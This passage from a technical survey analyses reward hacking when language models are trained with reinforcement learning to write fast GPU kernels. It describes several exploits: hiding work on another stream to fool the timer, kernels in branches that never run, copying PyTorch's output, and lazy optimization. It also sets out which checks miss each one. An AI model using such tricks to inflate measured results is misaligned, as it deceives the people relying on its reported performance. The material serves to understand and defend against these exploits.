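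Even a stronger model fails the hardest tasks, where a cheat can then be the only kind of attempt that earns a reward. Before its training, QwQ-32B wrote at least one correct kernel for 56% of Kevin's evaluation tasks, given 16 attempts of eight rounds each. On the other 44%, a cheat that passed the tests would have had no correct honest kernel to be compared with. Kevin's format checks are more dependable on such tasks, because a detected copy scores 0 like the failed attempts in its group, and a group with equal scores has no effect on training.

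### How an exploit spreads over many steps

One update changes the model only slightly. An exploit spreads because each update makes it more likely to appear in later groups, where it earns reward again.

A simplified model shows how the growth speeds up. Suppose one choice decides whether a program uses the exploit, the model makes that choice with probability $p$, and every other program fails. While $p$ is small, a group rarely contains more than one exploit, and that one has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. Doubling $p$ doubles how often this happens, and each occurrence raises $p$ roughly in proportion to its current value. The average change per step is therefore

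$$\Delta p \approx \eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each doubling takes about half as many steps as the one before, so an exploit can stay rare for most of a run and then take over quickly.

Once the exploit is common, a group contains several copies of it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with a two-valued reward, each winner's advantage is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ is the number of winners and $n^-$ the number of losers. The table gives this advantage for a group of 16. The values are nearly the same if the exploit's false score is 18 and the other programs are honest kernels with rewards around 1, because the honest rewards differ little from each other compared with their distance from 18.

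| Exploits in the group | Advantage of each exploit | Total for all exploits | Advantage of each other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | +5.29 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.73 | +6.93 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +8.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | +6.93 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | +3.87 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | none left |

As an exploit spreads, each program that uses it gets a smaller advantage, but the total push towards the exploit grows until half the group uses it. When 15 of the 16 programs cheat, the one honest program gets an advantage of −3.87, so the update strongly discourages honest work. When all 16 cheat and get the same score, the group does nothing to move the model away from the exploit. If their false scores differ, standardising enlarges the differences and training improves the exploit.

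Updates from different tasks can also push the model towards the same exploit of the harness. The hidden-stream trick, for example, works on any task with the same timer, whereas scaling rows instead of multiplying matrices helps only where a matrix is diagonal.

Ratio clipping slows the spread of an exploit. Kevin's upper clipping limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% per batch. If an exploit depends on one unlikely token, raising that token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 would take about 25 batches at that rate. Kevin's final run had 40 batches, so the limit alone wouldn't have prevented the exploit from becoming dominant.

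An exploit that the model never samples has no advantage and gets no direct push. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $N$ samples contains both successes and failures as

$$1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

and every other group has no effect on the update. If only the exploit succeeds and its probability is 1 in 1,000, about 1.6% of groups of 16 are mixed. At 1 in a million, the share is 0.0016%. Kevin's final run used eight tasks per step and 64 programs per task, which makes about 20,000 programs over 40 steps. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about 20 times in such a run, but one with a probability of 1 in a million would have only a 2% chance of appearing at all.

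This protection is weak. A longer run samples more programs, and legitimate learning may make the model more likely to find the exploit. For example, a model that learns to use several streams for a real speedup may become more likely to hide work on one of them.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its reference copy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail as a defence against extreme rewards when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

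They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's judgements supplies the score. They write this score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. For fast code, $V$ would be the real speedup and $X$ the amount by which the harness overstates it. Training maximises the expected score minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

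Here $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Kwa and colleagues show that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

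The proof constructs such a policy, which scores above a threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This raises the average score by about $c$ or more, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of how much more often the new policy exceeds the threshold than the base policy does. If the reward has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises.

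The table gives the results for $c = 10$. The base policy exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold $t$ | New policy's chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If the true utility is light-tailed, it stays close to its value under the base policy when the KL divergence is near zero. The score can then rise without limit while the model becomes no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

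A light-tailed or bounded score rules this out, because a small KL divergence then permits only a small rise in the expected score. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty provably makes the expected utility grow without limit.

Neither result shows that a bounded reward prevents cheating. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training with a faulty correctness test, notes that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not its direction. The penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it is the same for moving towards an exploit as for moving towards an equally unlikely legitimate program.

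### How far the theory applies to speed rewards

Kevin trains with a KL coefficient of 0, so it has no KL penalty and can't rely on any guarantee from one. Baronio and colleagues also tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, to stop the model from producing nonsense rather than to prevent cheating. The penalty slowed learning and didn't make training more stable.

The proof shows that harmful policies exist even with a penalty, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the heavy-tailed example, the base policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion samples. A run of 20,000 programs would almost certainly never produce such a score, so GRPO would have no such program to reinforce.

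It isn't known whether errors in speed scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. Speedup differs from those scores because it becomes enormous when the measured time is near zero. CUDA-L1's final speedups are strongly skewed, but a few summary figures aren't enough to determine the shape of the tail. Strictly speaking, no measured speedup is heavy-tailed, because the timer can't resolve arbitrarily short times, but Kwa and colleagues treat a score as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

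One of their theorems needs no KL penalty and is more relevant to Kevin. It concerns selecting only the outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a much heavier tail, the average utility of the selected outputs approaches the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. The highest-scoring programs would then be no faster, on average, than programs chosen at random. Independence is doubtful for code, though, because when a program hides its work on another stream, the size of the timing error depends on how efficiently it does that work.

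GRPO also differs from the theory because it standardises rewards before the update, so a score of 18 or 180 never enters at full size. Heavy tails can still do harm. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on scores from a small reward model. They made the tails heavier by raising each score's absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so any difference in the results comes from their sizes.

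A stronger reward model, which played no part in training, served as the measure of real quality. Under a KL penalty with the heavier-tailed scores, real quality first rose and then collapsed while the training score generally kept rising. It was much steadier when they replaced KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ from 2 to 10:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

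The power makes the Rényi divergence large when a policy raises the probability of a very rare output by a large factor, even if the output remains rare. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8. It rises with the threshold, whereas the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fixed limit on this divergence limits how much the expected score can rise. Their proof assumes tails thinner than any power law, so it wouldn't cover speedups if near-zero timings gave them a power-law tail. The experiment also differs from kernel training because it used chat responses with artificially heavy tails and measured quality by another model's score.

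Bounding the reward is a simpler way to remove a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can backfire when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped. Similarly, with a cap at 3, the kernel for diagonal matrices that runs 64 times as fast as the reference would get no more reward than one that runs three times as fast.

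## Bounding the speed reward with caps, logarithms, sigmoids and steps

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the advantage of a false score, but it leaves the programs with valid scores in the same group with negative and nearly equal advantages. Designers can recover some of the lost signal by shrinking large scores before GRPO compares them, using caps, logarithms, sigmoids (smooth curves that level off at both ends) or small sets of fixed reward levels. These transforms are all monotone, so they never reverse the order of two scores, but they can make different scores equal.

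### Caps and logarithms

The simplest cap replaces a speedup $s$ with $\min(s, c)$ for some limit $c$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, combine a cap with a logarithm. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. A program earns 0.4 if it compiles, another 1.0 if its output is correct, and then a speed bonus of

$$r_{\text{perf}} = \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right) \quad \text{for } s \ge 1$$

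The bonus stops growing at a speedup of 4, so a program can earn at most 2.9 in total. The stated purpose is to reward real speedups without letting noisy timings, compilation effects or outliers from automatic tuning dominate.

Because of the square, this curve is almost flat near $s = 1$, unlike an ordinary logarithm. An improvement from 1.0 to 1.1 adds only 0.007, while one from 3.0 to 3.1 adds 0.057, eight times as much. Between 2 and 4 the bonus rises in nearly a straight line, from 0.375 to 1.5, so the formula doesn't compress large gains below the cap. The flat start reduces the effect of timing noise, since a program that is only as fast as the reference but measures 1.03 gains less than 0.001.

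An implementation needs the condition $s \ge 1$ because the square of a negative logarithm is positive. Without the condition, a program four times slower than the reference would earn the full 1.5.

Liu and colleagues describe the cap as a conservative safeguard and say that typical speedups in training stay well below it. Yet four of their five case-study kernels have speedups above 4 (4.22, 5.18, 6.79 and 9.13). The kernel with a speedup of 9.13 earns the same reward, 2.9, as the one with a speedup of 5.18.

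Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use a plain logarithm with a limit at each end:

$$R_{\text{speed}} = \text{clip}(\log_2 s,\ -0.5,\ 4)$$

Each doubling of the speedup adds 1 to the reward, whether from 1 to 2 or from 8 to 16. The upper limit corresponds to a speedup of 16 and the lower limit to about 0.71. The limits are meant to stabilise training and keep extreme speedups from dominating the reward.

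A logarithmic speed reward needs a lower limit because it falls without bound as a program gets slower. Without one, a correct program eight times slower than its reference would score −3, the same as code that doesn't compile. Even with the chosen limit, a correct program that runs at half the reference's speed scores −0.5, while a program that passes only four tests out of five scores −0.4, because the penalty for failing tests is 2 points multiplied by the share failed. Unless the other terms in the reward make up the difference, training favours the incorrect program.

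The right upper limit also depends on the reference. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' two training tasks, the model translates C programs into CUDA, and the reference runs sequentially on a CPU. Large speedups are normal there, and the trained model reached a geometric mean speedup of 11 on their own test set. Many legitimate programs must therefore be close to the cap of 16 or above it, where they earn about the same reward as any cheat.

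*DRTriton* (Guo, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses $\log s$ without limits to reward a model that translates PyTorch programs into Triton kernels. For a comparison with GRPO, it gave correct programs a reward of $1 + \log s$ and incorrect ones 0. If the logarithm is natural, a correct program more than 2.7 times slower than PyTorch gets a negative reward, which is less than an incorrect one gets.

### Sigmoids

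Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. An incorrect program earns 0, and a correct one earns

$$r = \sigma(1 + s - 1.8), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The 1 is credit for correctness, and $s$ is the speedup over TorchInductor, the default backend of PyTorch's compiler. A correct program that matches the compiler's speed earns 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns 0.77, and no program can earn more than 1.

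The shift of 1.8 sets the balance between correctness and speed. With a shift of 4, the same two programs would earn 0.12 and 0.27, and a program four times as fast as the compiler would earn 0.73, leaving most of the range for speed. With 1.8, a correct program that only matches the compiler's speed earns more than half of the maximum reward. The results reflect this balance. On 264 tasks with one attempt each, the share of correct programs rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the share that beat TorchInductor rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the modest gain in average speed partly to the shift and partly to the harder tasks that the trained model could solve. They don't compare the sigmoid with any other curve.

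A fuller argument for sigmoids comes from training on human preferences, where a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward. It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid to the difference:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

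If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the result is the probability, under the reward model, that the new answer is preferred to the reference answer.

They argue for a bounded reward because very large rewards make the critic unreliable. The critic is an extra network that PPO trains to predict future reward; GRPO has no critic. It learns by minimising squared error, and very large rewards make its targets vary widely. Its predictions then become unreliable, as do the advantages that PPO computes from them.

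Centring determines where learning is fastest. At the start of training, the model's answers resemble the reference answers, so the differences in score are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. As scores rise, the curve flattens and the incentive to raise them further weakens. Fu and colleagues consider this high-scoring region the most vulnerable to reward hacking.

They tested this by training Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, with PPO. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, and the win rate is how often it judged the new answers better. Reward hacking showed up as a rising score with a falling win rate. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training data.

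| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.10% |
| Standardised with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 with running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.81% |

Clipping's failure is surprising, because it limits every reward. It probably failed because its limits move. As the model learns to earn higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the upper limit, so there is always more reward to gain. Rescaling and the sigmoid both keep the reward between 0 and 1 throughout. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the score also reduced the hacking.

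The benefit was smaller under GRPO. This fits the explanation about the critic, but it makes the result weaker evidence for the many kernel projects that use GRPO.

For speed, a natural centred score is $\ln s$, which is zero when a program matches its reference. The formula then simplifies to

$$\sigma(\ln s) = \frac{s}{1+s} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{reference}} + T_{\text{generated}}}$$

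A program as fast as the reference would earn a reward of 0.5, one twice as fast 0.67 and one 18 times as fast 0.95. Makora instead applies its sigmoid to the raw speedup, and the curve is steepest at a speedup of 0.8. GPT-5's correct kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 0.73 before training, so GPT-5 also started near the steepest part of its reward curve.

### Steps

Dai and colleagues replaced the continuous speed score in CUDA Agent with four levels. They compare each program with PyTorch's ordinary (eager) mode and with torch.compile:

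$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program is incorrect} \\ 3 & \text{if it takes over 5\% less time than both baselines} \\ 2 & \text{if it takes over 5\% less time than eager mode only} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Taking 5% less time is a speedup of about 1.053. The reward uses levels because raw speedup suffered from outliers and favoured easy kernels. If one task allows a 20-fold gain and another only 10%, raw speedup gives far larger rewards on the first, though the work may have been easier. With levels, a good kernel earns 3 on either task.

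The drawback is that the reward jumps at each threshold. When both baselines take the same time, a measured speedup of 1.05 earns 1 and one of 1.06 earns 3. That difference of 2 is as large as the difference between an incorrect program and a correct one, so a small timing error can change the reward a great deal near a threshold but has no effect elsewhere. Under Makora's sigmoid, raising the speedup from 1.05 to 1.06 adds about 0.002 to the reward.

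Steps also produce many ties, and in GRPO a group whose programs all reach the same level has no effect on the update. CUDA Agent avoids this because it uses PPO, which compares each reward with the critic's prediction instead of the group average.

### The same speedups under each formula

The table shows the reward for a correct program under each published formula. The first three reward columns contain only the speed term, while the sigmoid and step columns also include credit for correctness.

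| Speedup | Capped squared log | Clipped log | Natural log | Sigmoid | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 2 or 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 2 or 3 |
| 18 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 |
| 120 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 4.79 | 1.00 | 2 or 3 |

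(For the steps, the speedup is relative to eager mode, and the level also depends on torch.compile's time.)

GRPO responds to differences between rewards, so the spacing of the numbers in a column matters more than their size. With raw speedup as the reward, the gap between 1.1 and a false speedup of 18 is 42 times the gap between 1.1 and 1.5. The ratio falls to about 12 for the capped squared logarithm, 9 for either of the other logarithms and 4.5 for the sigmoid. It also depends on the range of the genuine speedups. If they were between 2 and 4, the capped squared logarithm would separate them well and the sigmoid much less so.

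### Experiments with bounded rewards

Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison with raw speedup. They trained CUDA Agent once with the four levels as the reward and once with the speedup over torch.compile, giving incorrect programs −1 in both cases. They tested both models on the 250 KernelBench tasks and scored each attempt by its fastest solution.

| Measure | Raw speedup | Steps |
|---|---|---|
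| Correct | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than eager mode | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than torch.compile | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric mean speedup over eager mode | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Geometric mean speedup over torch.compile | 1.25 | 2.11 |

The share faster than torch.compile is close to what the top level rewards, so the step reward has a built-in advantage on that measure. Average speedup is a tougher test because the step reward gives nothing extra for gains beyond 5%, yet the model trained on it still produced much faster code. Both models presumably received the instructions to keep working until they beat torch.compile by at least 5%, and counting the best solution also helps any model that tries several approaches.

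The same gain may not appear under GRPO. Part of it may come from making rewards easier for the critic to predict, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which already reduces the influence of tasks with large speedups.

Guo and colleagues compared the logarithm of the speedup with several powers of it as the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each reward on single-operation programs and tested it on tasks of the same kind.

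| Speed reward | Correct | Correct and faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| $\log s$ | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| $s^{0.25}$ | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| $s^{0.5}$ | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| $s^{0.75}$ | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| $s$ (raw speedup) | 32.0% | 3.1% |

These percentages all match whole numbers out of 97, so the test set probably had about 97 programs. If so, training with the logarithm produced 41 correct programs and training with raw speedup produced 31, a difference that could be chance. The difference in faster programs, 18 against 3, is less likely to be chance, but it comes from one small model and apparently one training run per reward.

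The training method also limits what the comparison says about GRPO. Guo and colleagues use Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), which separates correct programs from incorrect ones and gives each correct program a weight proportional to

$$e^{r_s/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

where $r_s$ is the speed reward. If the logarithm is natural, this weight is $s^{10}$. A program with a speedup of 2 then weighs 1,024 times as much as one with a speedup of 1, compared with about 22,000 times for the raw reward. A false 18 would outweigh an honest 1.3 by about 260 billion to one even with the logarithm. At this setting the logarithm offers no useful protection from outliers.

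Stronger compression doesn't explain the ranking either. With $s^{0.5}$, a speedup of 2 weighs only 63 times as much as a speedup of 1, yet that reward did much worse than the logarithm. The logarithm may have done better because it is the steepest of the five curves below a speedup of 1. Even in the best run, more than half of the correct kernels were no faster than PyTorch, so distinguishing slow kernels from very slow ones may have mattered more than how the reward treated extreme scores.

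The evidence for the AMD reward is weaker. Liu and colleagues give a qualitative table of how sensitive training on Triton kernels was to each part of the design. They rate removing the standard deviation as critical and the credit for compiling as highly important. The exact size of that credit, 0.2 or 0.4, had a low to medium effect. The speed cap had a low effect and served to stabilise late training against noisy speedups above 15. They don't list the caps they tried or give final scores for them. Mahmud and colleagues report no comparison with and without their limits.

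These experiments measure correctness and speed, but none of them counts the exploits found under each reward. CUDA Agent's results don't suggest that a timing exploit spread under the raw reward, because a successful one would probably have raised the measured speedups, which were lower than under the stepped reward. The steps seem to have made learning more effective, which is a good reason to use them whether or not they prevent reward hacking.

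Not every project bounds the reward. Kevin adds the unbounded speedup to its correctness bonus, and two other kernel-writing projects, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) and *daVinci-kernel*, also keep raw speedup. An unbounded reward preserves the incentive to improve a kernel that is already fast, which any cap eventually removes. It also makes the result depend more on accurate timing and on checks that catch exploits.

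### Why a bounded reward still favours the cheat

The formulas can be compared on the eight-program group from the previous section, which has two failures, five honest programs and a cheat measured at 18. Capping the reward at 3 lowers the mean from 2.94 to 1.06 and the standard deviation from 5.71 to 0.87. The best honest program's advantage rises from −0.29 to +0.27, and the cheat's falls from +2.64 to +2.22.

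The next table repeats the calculation for the other formulas and standardises the rewards each time. It assumes that the two failed programs compile but pass no tests, and that PyTorch's eager and compiled modes take the same time. The last row scores correct programs by rank, from 1 for the slowest to 6 for the fastest, and gives failures 0.

| Reward | Each failure | Honest, 0.9 | Honest, 1.3 | Cheat |
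|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.29 | +2.64 |
| Cap at 3 | −1.21 | −0.19 | +0.27 | +2.22 |
| 1 + natural log | −1.03 | −0.24 | +0.09 | +2.41 |
| Clipped log | −1.19 | −0.13 | +0.17 | +2.25 |
| Capped squared log | −1.30 | +0.07 | +0.14 | +2.13 |
| Sigmoid | −1.55 | +0.13 | +0.44 | +1.65 |
| Steps | −1.51 | −0.30 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Rank | −1.24 | −0.77 | +1.12 | +1.59 |

(The clipped-log row includes only the speed term and the penalty for failed tests.)

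Every transform gives the best honest program a positive advantage, so the update now reinforces it. The sigmoid and the capped squared logarithm give all five honest programs a positive advantage, largely because their reward for correctness is large compared with the extra reward for a high speedup. But the capped squared logarithm barely distinguishes a speedup of 1.3 from one of 0.9, since its curve is flat in that range. It separates those two programs by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the simple cap.

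Ranking gives the best honest program a larger advantage than any other rule in the table does, and an even larger false score wouldn't change the advantages. However, ranking is sensitive to noise. Speedups of 1.00 and 1.01 are one rank apart, the same as speedups of 1.3 and 18, so random differences between nearly identical programs would produce large advantages. The system by Mahmud and colleagues comes closest of these systems to a reward based on rank, because it includes a small network that learned to score code from pairs of fast and slow programs.

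The cheat has the highest advantage in every row, though under steps it ties with three honest programs. No other monotone transform would do better. If $f$ never reverses the order of two scores and the cheat measures faster than an honest program, then

$$s_{\text{cheat}} > s_{\text{honest}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(s_{\text{cheat}}) \ge f(s_{\text{honest}})$$

Standardising preserves this order. The highest reward in a group can't be below the group's mean, so the program that earns it never receives a negative advantage. Bounding the reward can therefore weaken the push towards a top-scoring exploit, or leave the exploit tied with other programs, but it can't make the exploit's advantage negative.

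A non-monotone rule can penalise cheating, as MusaCoder's does by treating anomalous speedups as failures. But any formula that depends only on the measured speedup must give a real 64-fold gain and a false one the same reward, so telling them apart requires information other than the timing.

### Adding information about what the program does

Makora's harness looks for that information in the code. Without running the program, it lists the Triton kernels defined there and follows references from the entry point to check whether at least one can be reached. If none can, the reward is zero, so a plain call to PyTorch scores the same as a program that doesn't compile, however fast it runs. Because this check doesn't depend on speed, it can rank a slower program above a faster one, which no cap can do.

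Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of cheating, and the check doesn't cover all of them. In one kind, the kernel sits in a branch that never runs, because an earlier condition is always true and sends the program to PyTorch. The kernel's name still appears in the code, so the check as they describe it would probably count the kernel as reachable. In another, PyTorch does all the real work and the generated kernel only copies the result. For such cases, the harness uses a second instance of GPT-5 to judge the program, giving it a list of known cheats and a category for unknown ones.

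To check that the program depends on each generated kernel, Guo and colleagues replace the kernel with one that does nothing. This should catch a kernel that never runs or whose output the program discards. It wouldn't catch the copying kernel, because the output is missing without the copy.

A program can also use its own kernel legitimately but only for a trivial part of the task, which *Dr. Kernel* calls lazy optimization. Kevin's larger model did something similar when it left the slow convolution in PyTorch. The measured speedup is about 1 and the output is correct, so you can't tell from the score that the model avoided the hard part.

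*Dr. Kernel* adds a profiling term to the reward. A profiler records how long each operation runs on the GPU, which gives the generated kernels' share of the total time. This share was 0.014% in one example of lazy optimization and 86.15% in a program whose generated kernel did most of the computation.

Suppose the lazy program has a speedup of 1.02 and the other program, which is still poorly tuned, has 0.95. Any reward that depends only on speedup and strictly increases with it ranks the lazy program first. If the reward adds the share to the speedup, the lazy program scores 1.02 and the other scores 1.81, so training favours the program with more room to improve.

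A model might try to raise the share by making its own kernel slower. Let $T$ be the reference's running time, $a$ the time the new program spends in PyTorch and $k$ the time it spends in its own kernel. If these make up the whole running time, the speedup plus the share is

$$\frac{T}{a+k} + \frac{k}{a+k} = \frac{T+k}{a+k}$$

This falls as $k$ grows, provided $a$ is smaller than $T$. Slowing the kernel down therefore raises the reward only if the PyTorch part alone takes longer than the whole reference. If the share had a larger weight than the speedup, slowing the kernel down could raise the reward at a much smaller $a$.

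The profiling term doesn't penalise the hidden-stream exploit. A program that uses the exploit does its work in its own kernels, so its share may be close to 100%. But the same profile could help expose the exploit if the profiler covers every stream. If the profiler counts 10 milliseconds of GPU work and the timer reports 0.5 milliseconds, the timer has probably missed some of the work. Programs can legitimately run kernels side by side, so only a large discrepancy would be suspicious.

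Mahmud and colleagues also reward code using a network trained on pairs of programs. It scores 11 features of the code, such as how regularly neighbouring threads access memory and how many threads run in each block. On KernelBench, adding this score to the speed and correctness rewards raised the share of correct programs from 84% to 93% and the geometric mean speedup from 4.3 to 6.41. But the features only describe what fast code usually looks like, so a program that cheats instead of doing the task could score highly if its memory access is well organised. The formula limits the speed part of the reward but not this part.

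They also subtract half the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. A kernel whose times vary by 10% loses 0.05, about as much as it would gain from being 3.5% faster. This penalises noisy timings but does not affect an exploit that gives the same false time on every run.

### Credit for programs that only compile

Partial credit helps at the opposite end of the scale, where a weak model rarely earns any reward. Liu and colleagues consider a pass/fail reward with groups of eight programs and a 6% success rate. The chance that all eight fail is $0.94^8$, or 61%, and such groups contribute nothing to training. Giving 0.4 to any program that compiles makes the rewards differ within many of these groups. Liu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of usable training signal from almost nothing to about 44%.

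In Kevin, such credit led to kernels that only compiled. To see how this can happen, suppose that in a group of eight programs, one compiles but gives wrong results and earns 0.4, one is correct and earns 1.4, and six don't compile and earn 0. The mean is 0.225, so the incorrect program is above average and becomes more likely. If a second correct program replaces a failure, the mean rises to 0.4 and the incorrect program has no effect. With a third, training starts to discourage it. The effect of partial credit therefore fades as the model improves, but on tasks the model can't solve, partial credit keeps rewarding code that only compiles.

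The AMD results show some of both effects. On TritonBench-G, a set of 184 Triton tasks, the model after reinforcement learning produced a program that compiled within three rounds on 67.9% of tasks, up from 27.7%, and a correct one on 33.2%, up from 10.3%. The share of tasks where a program compiled but none was correct doubled, from 17.4% to 34.7%. But the model also solved 49% of the tasks on which it produced compiling code, up from 37%, so it learned more than how to write code that compiles.

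The two projects' results may differ because Liu and colleagues began with a weaker model, trained it first on working kernels, and made correctness worth two and a half times as much as compilation. An incorrect program should never earn more than a correct one, however slow the correct one is. The AMD reward meets this condition because it gives 0.4 for compiling and at least 1.4 for a correct program. Under the clipped logarithm, a program that passes four tests out of five can earn more than a correct one. Under $1 + \log s$, a very slow correct program can earn less than an incorrect one.

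## Normalising rewards and clipping the result

A cap or a logarithm transforms each program's score independently of the others. Normalising measures how many standard deviations a score lies from the mean of a set of rewards, so a speedup of 3 may be extreme in one set and ordinary in another. Clipping the normalised score limits how far it can lie from the mean, but how strict that limit is depends on which rewards are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

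### Reward smoothing in CUDA-L1

Li and colleagues standardise rewards and then clip them, and they call this reward smoothing. They want no single high-scoring program to dominate training, whether it is legitimate or not. They need such a safeguard because DeepSeek-R1, the model that reviews suspicious programs, identified reward hacking only a little over 60% of the time. The formula is

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\ -k,\ k\right), \qquad k = 1.5$$

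They chose $k = 1.5$ because they consider a 1.5-fold speedup over PyTorch significant. But $k$ is a number of standard deviations, not a speedup. In units of speedup, the upper limit is $\mu + 1.5\sigma$, which equals 1.5 only for some values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, such as a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

CUDA-L1's speedups vary far more than that. The finished system has a mean speedup of 3.12 over the 250 tasks and a maximum of 120. The fastest program alone contributes $(120-3.12)^2/250 \approx 55$ to the variance, so the standard deviation is at least 7.4. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ came from these programs, the clip would start at a speedup of 14 or more. If the clip instead started at a speedup of 1.5, more than a quarter of the finished programs would exceed it and all receive the same reward.

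Li and colleagues describe $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the reward distribution, but they don't say whether that distribution covers one group, one task's history or the whole run. The choice matters because GRPO standardises the smoothed rewards again within each group.

The table shows what happens to the eight-program group that includes a cheat measured at 18. In the third row, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are calculated from the group, and in the last row they are fixed at 1.2 and 1.0.

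| Treatment | Each failure | Honest, 0.9 | Honest, 1.3 | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.29 | +2.64 |
| GRPO, then clip at 1.5 | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.29 | +1.50 |
| Smoothing with group statistics, then GRPO | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.23 | +2.62 |
| Smoothing with fixed statistics, then GRPO | −1.29 | −0.16 | +0.35 | +2.11 |

With group statistics, the clip reduces the cheat's normalised reward from 2.64 to 1.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the clipped values, which is 0.63, and this raises the cheat back to 2.62. The best honest program still has a negative advantage. If the other seven rewards were identical, the clip would have no effect on the final advantages, because one higher reward in such a group of eight always standardises to $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65.

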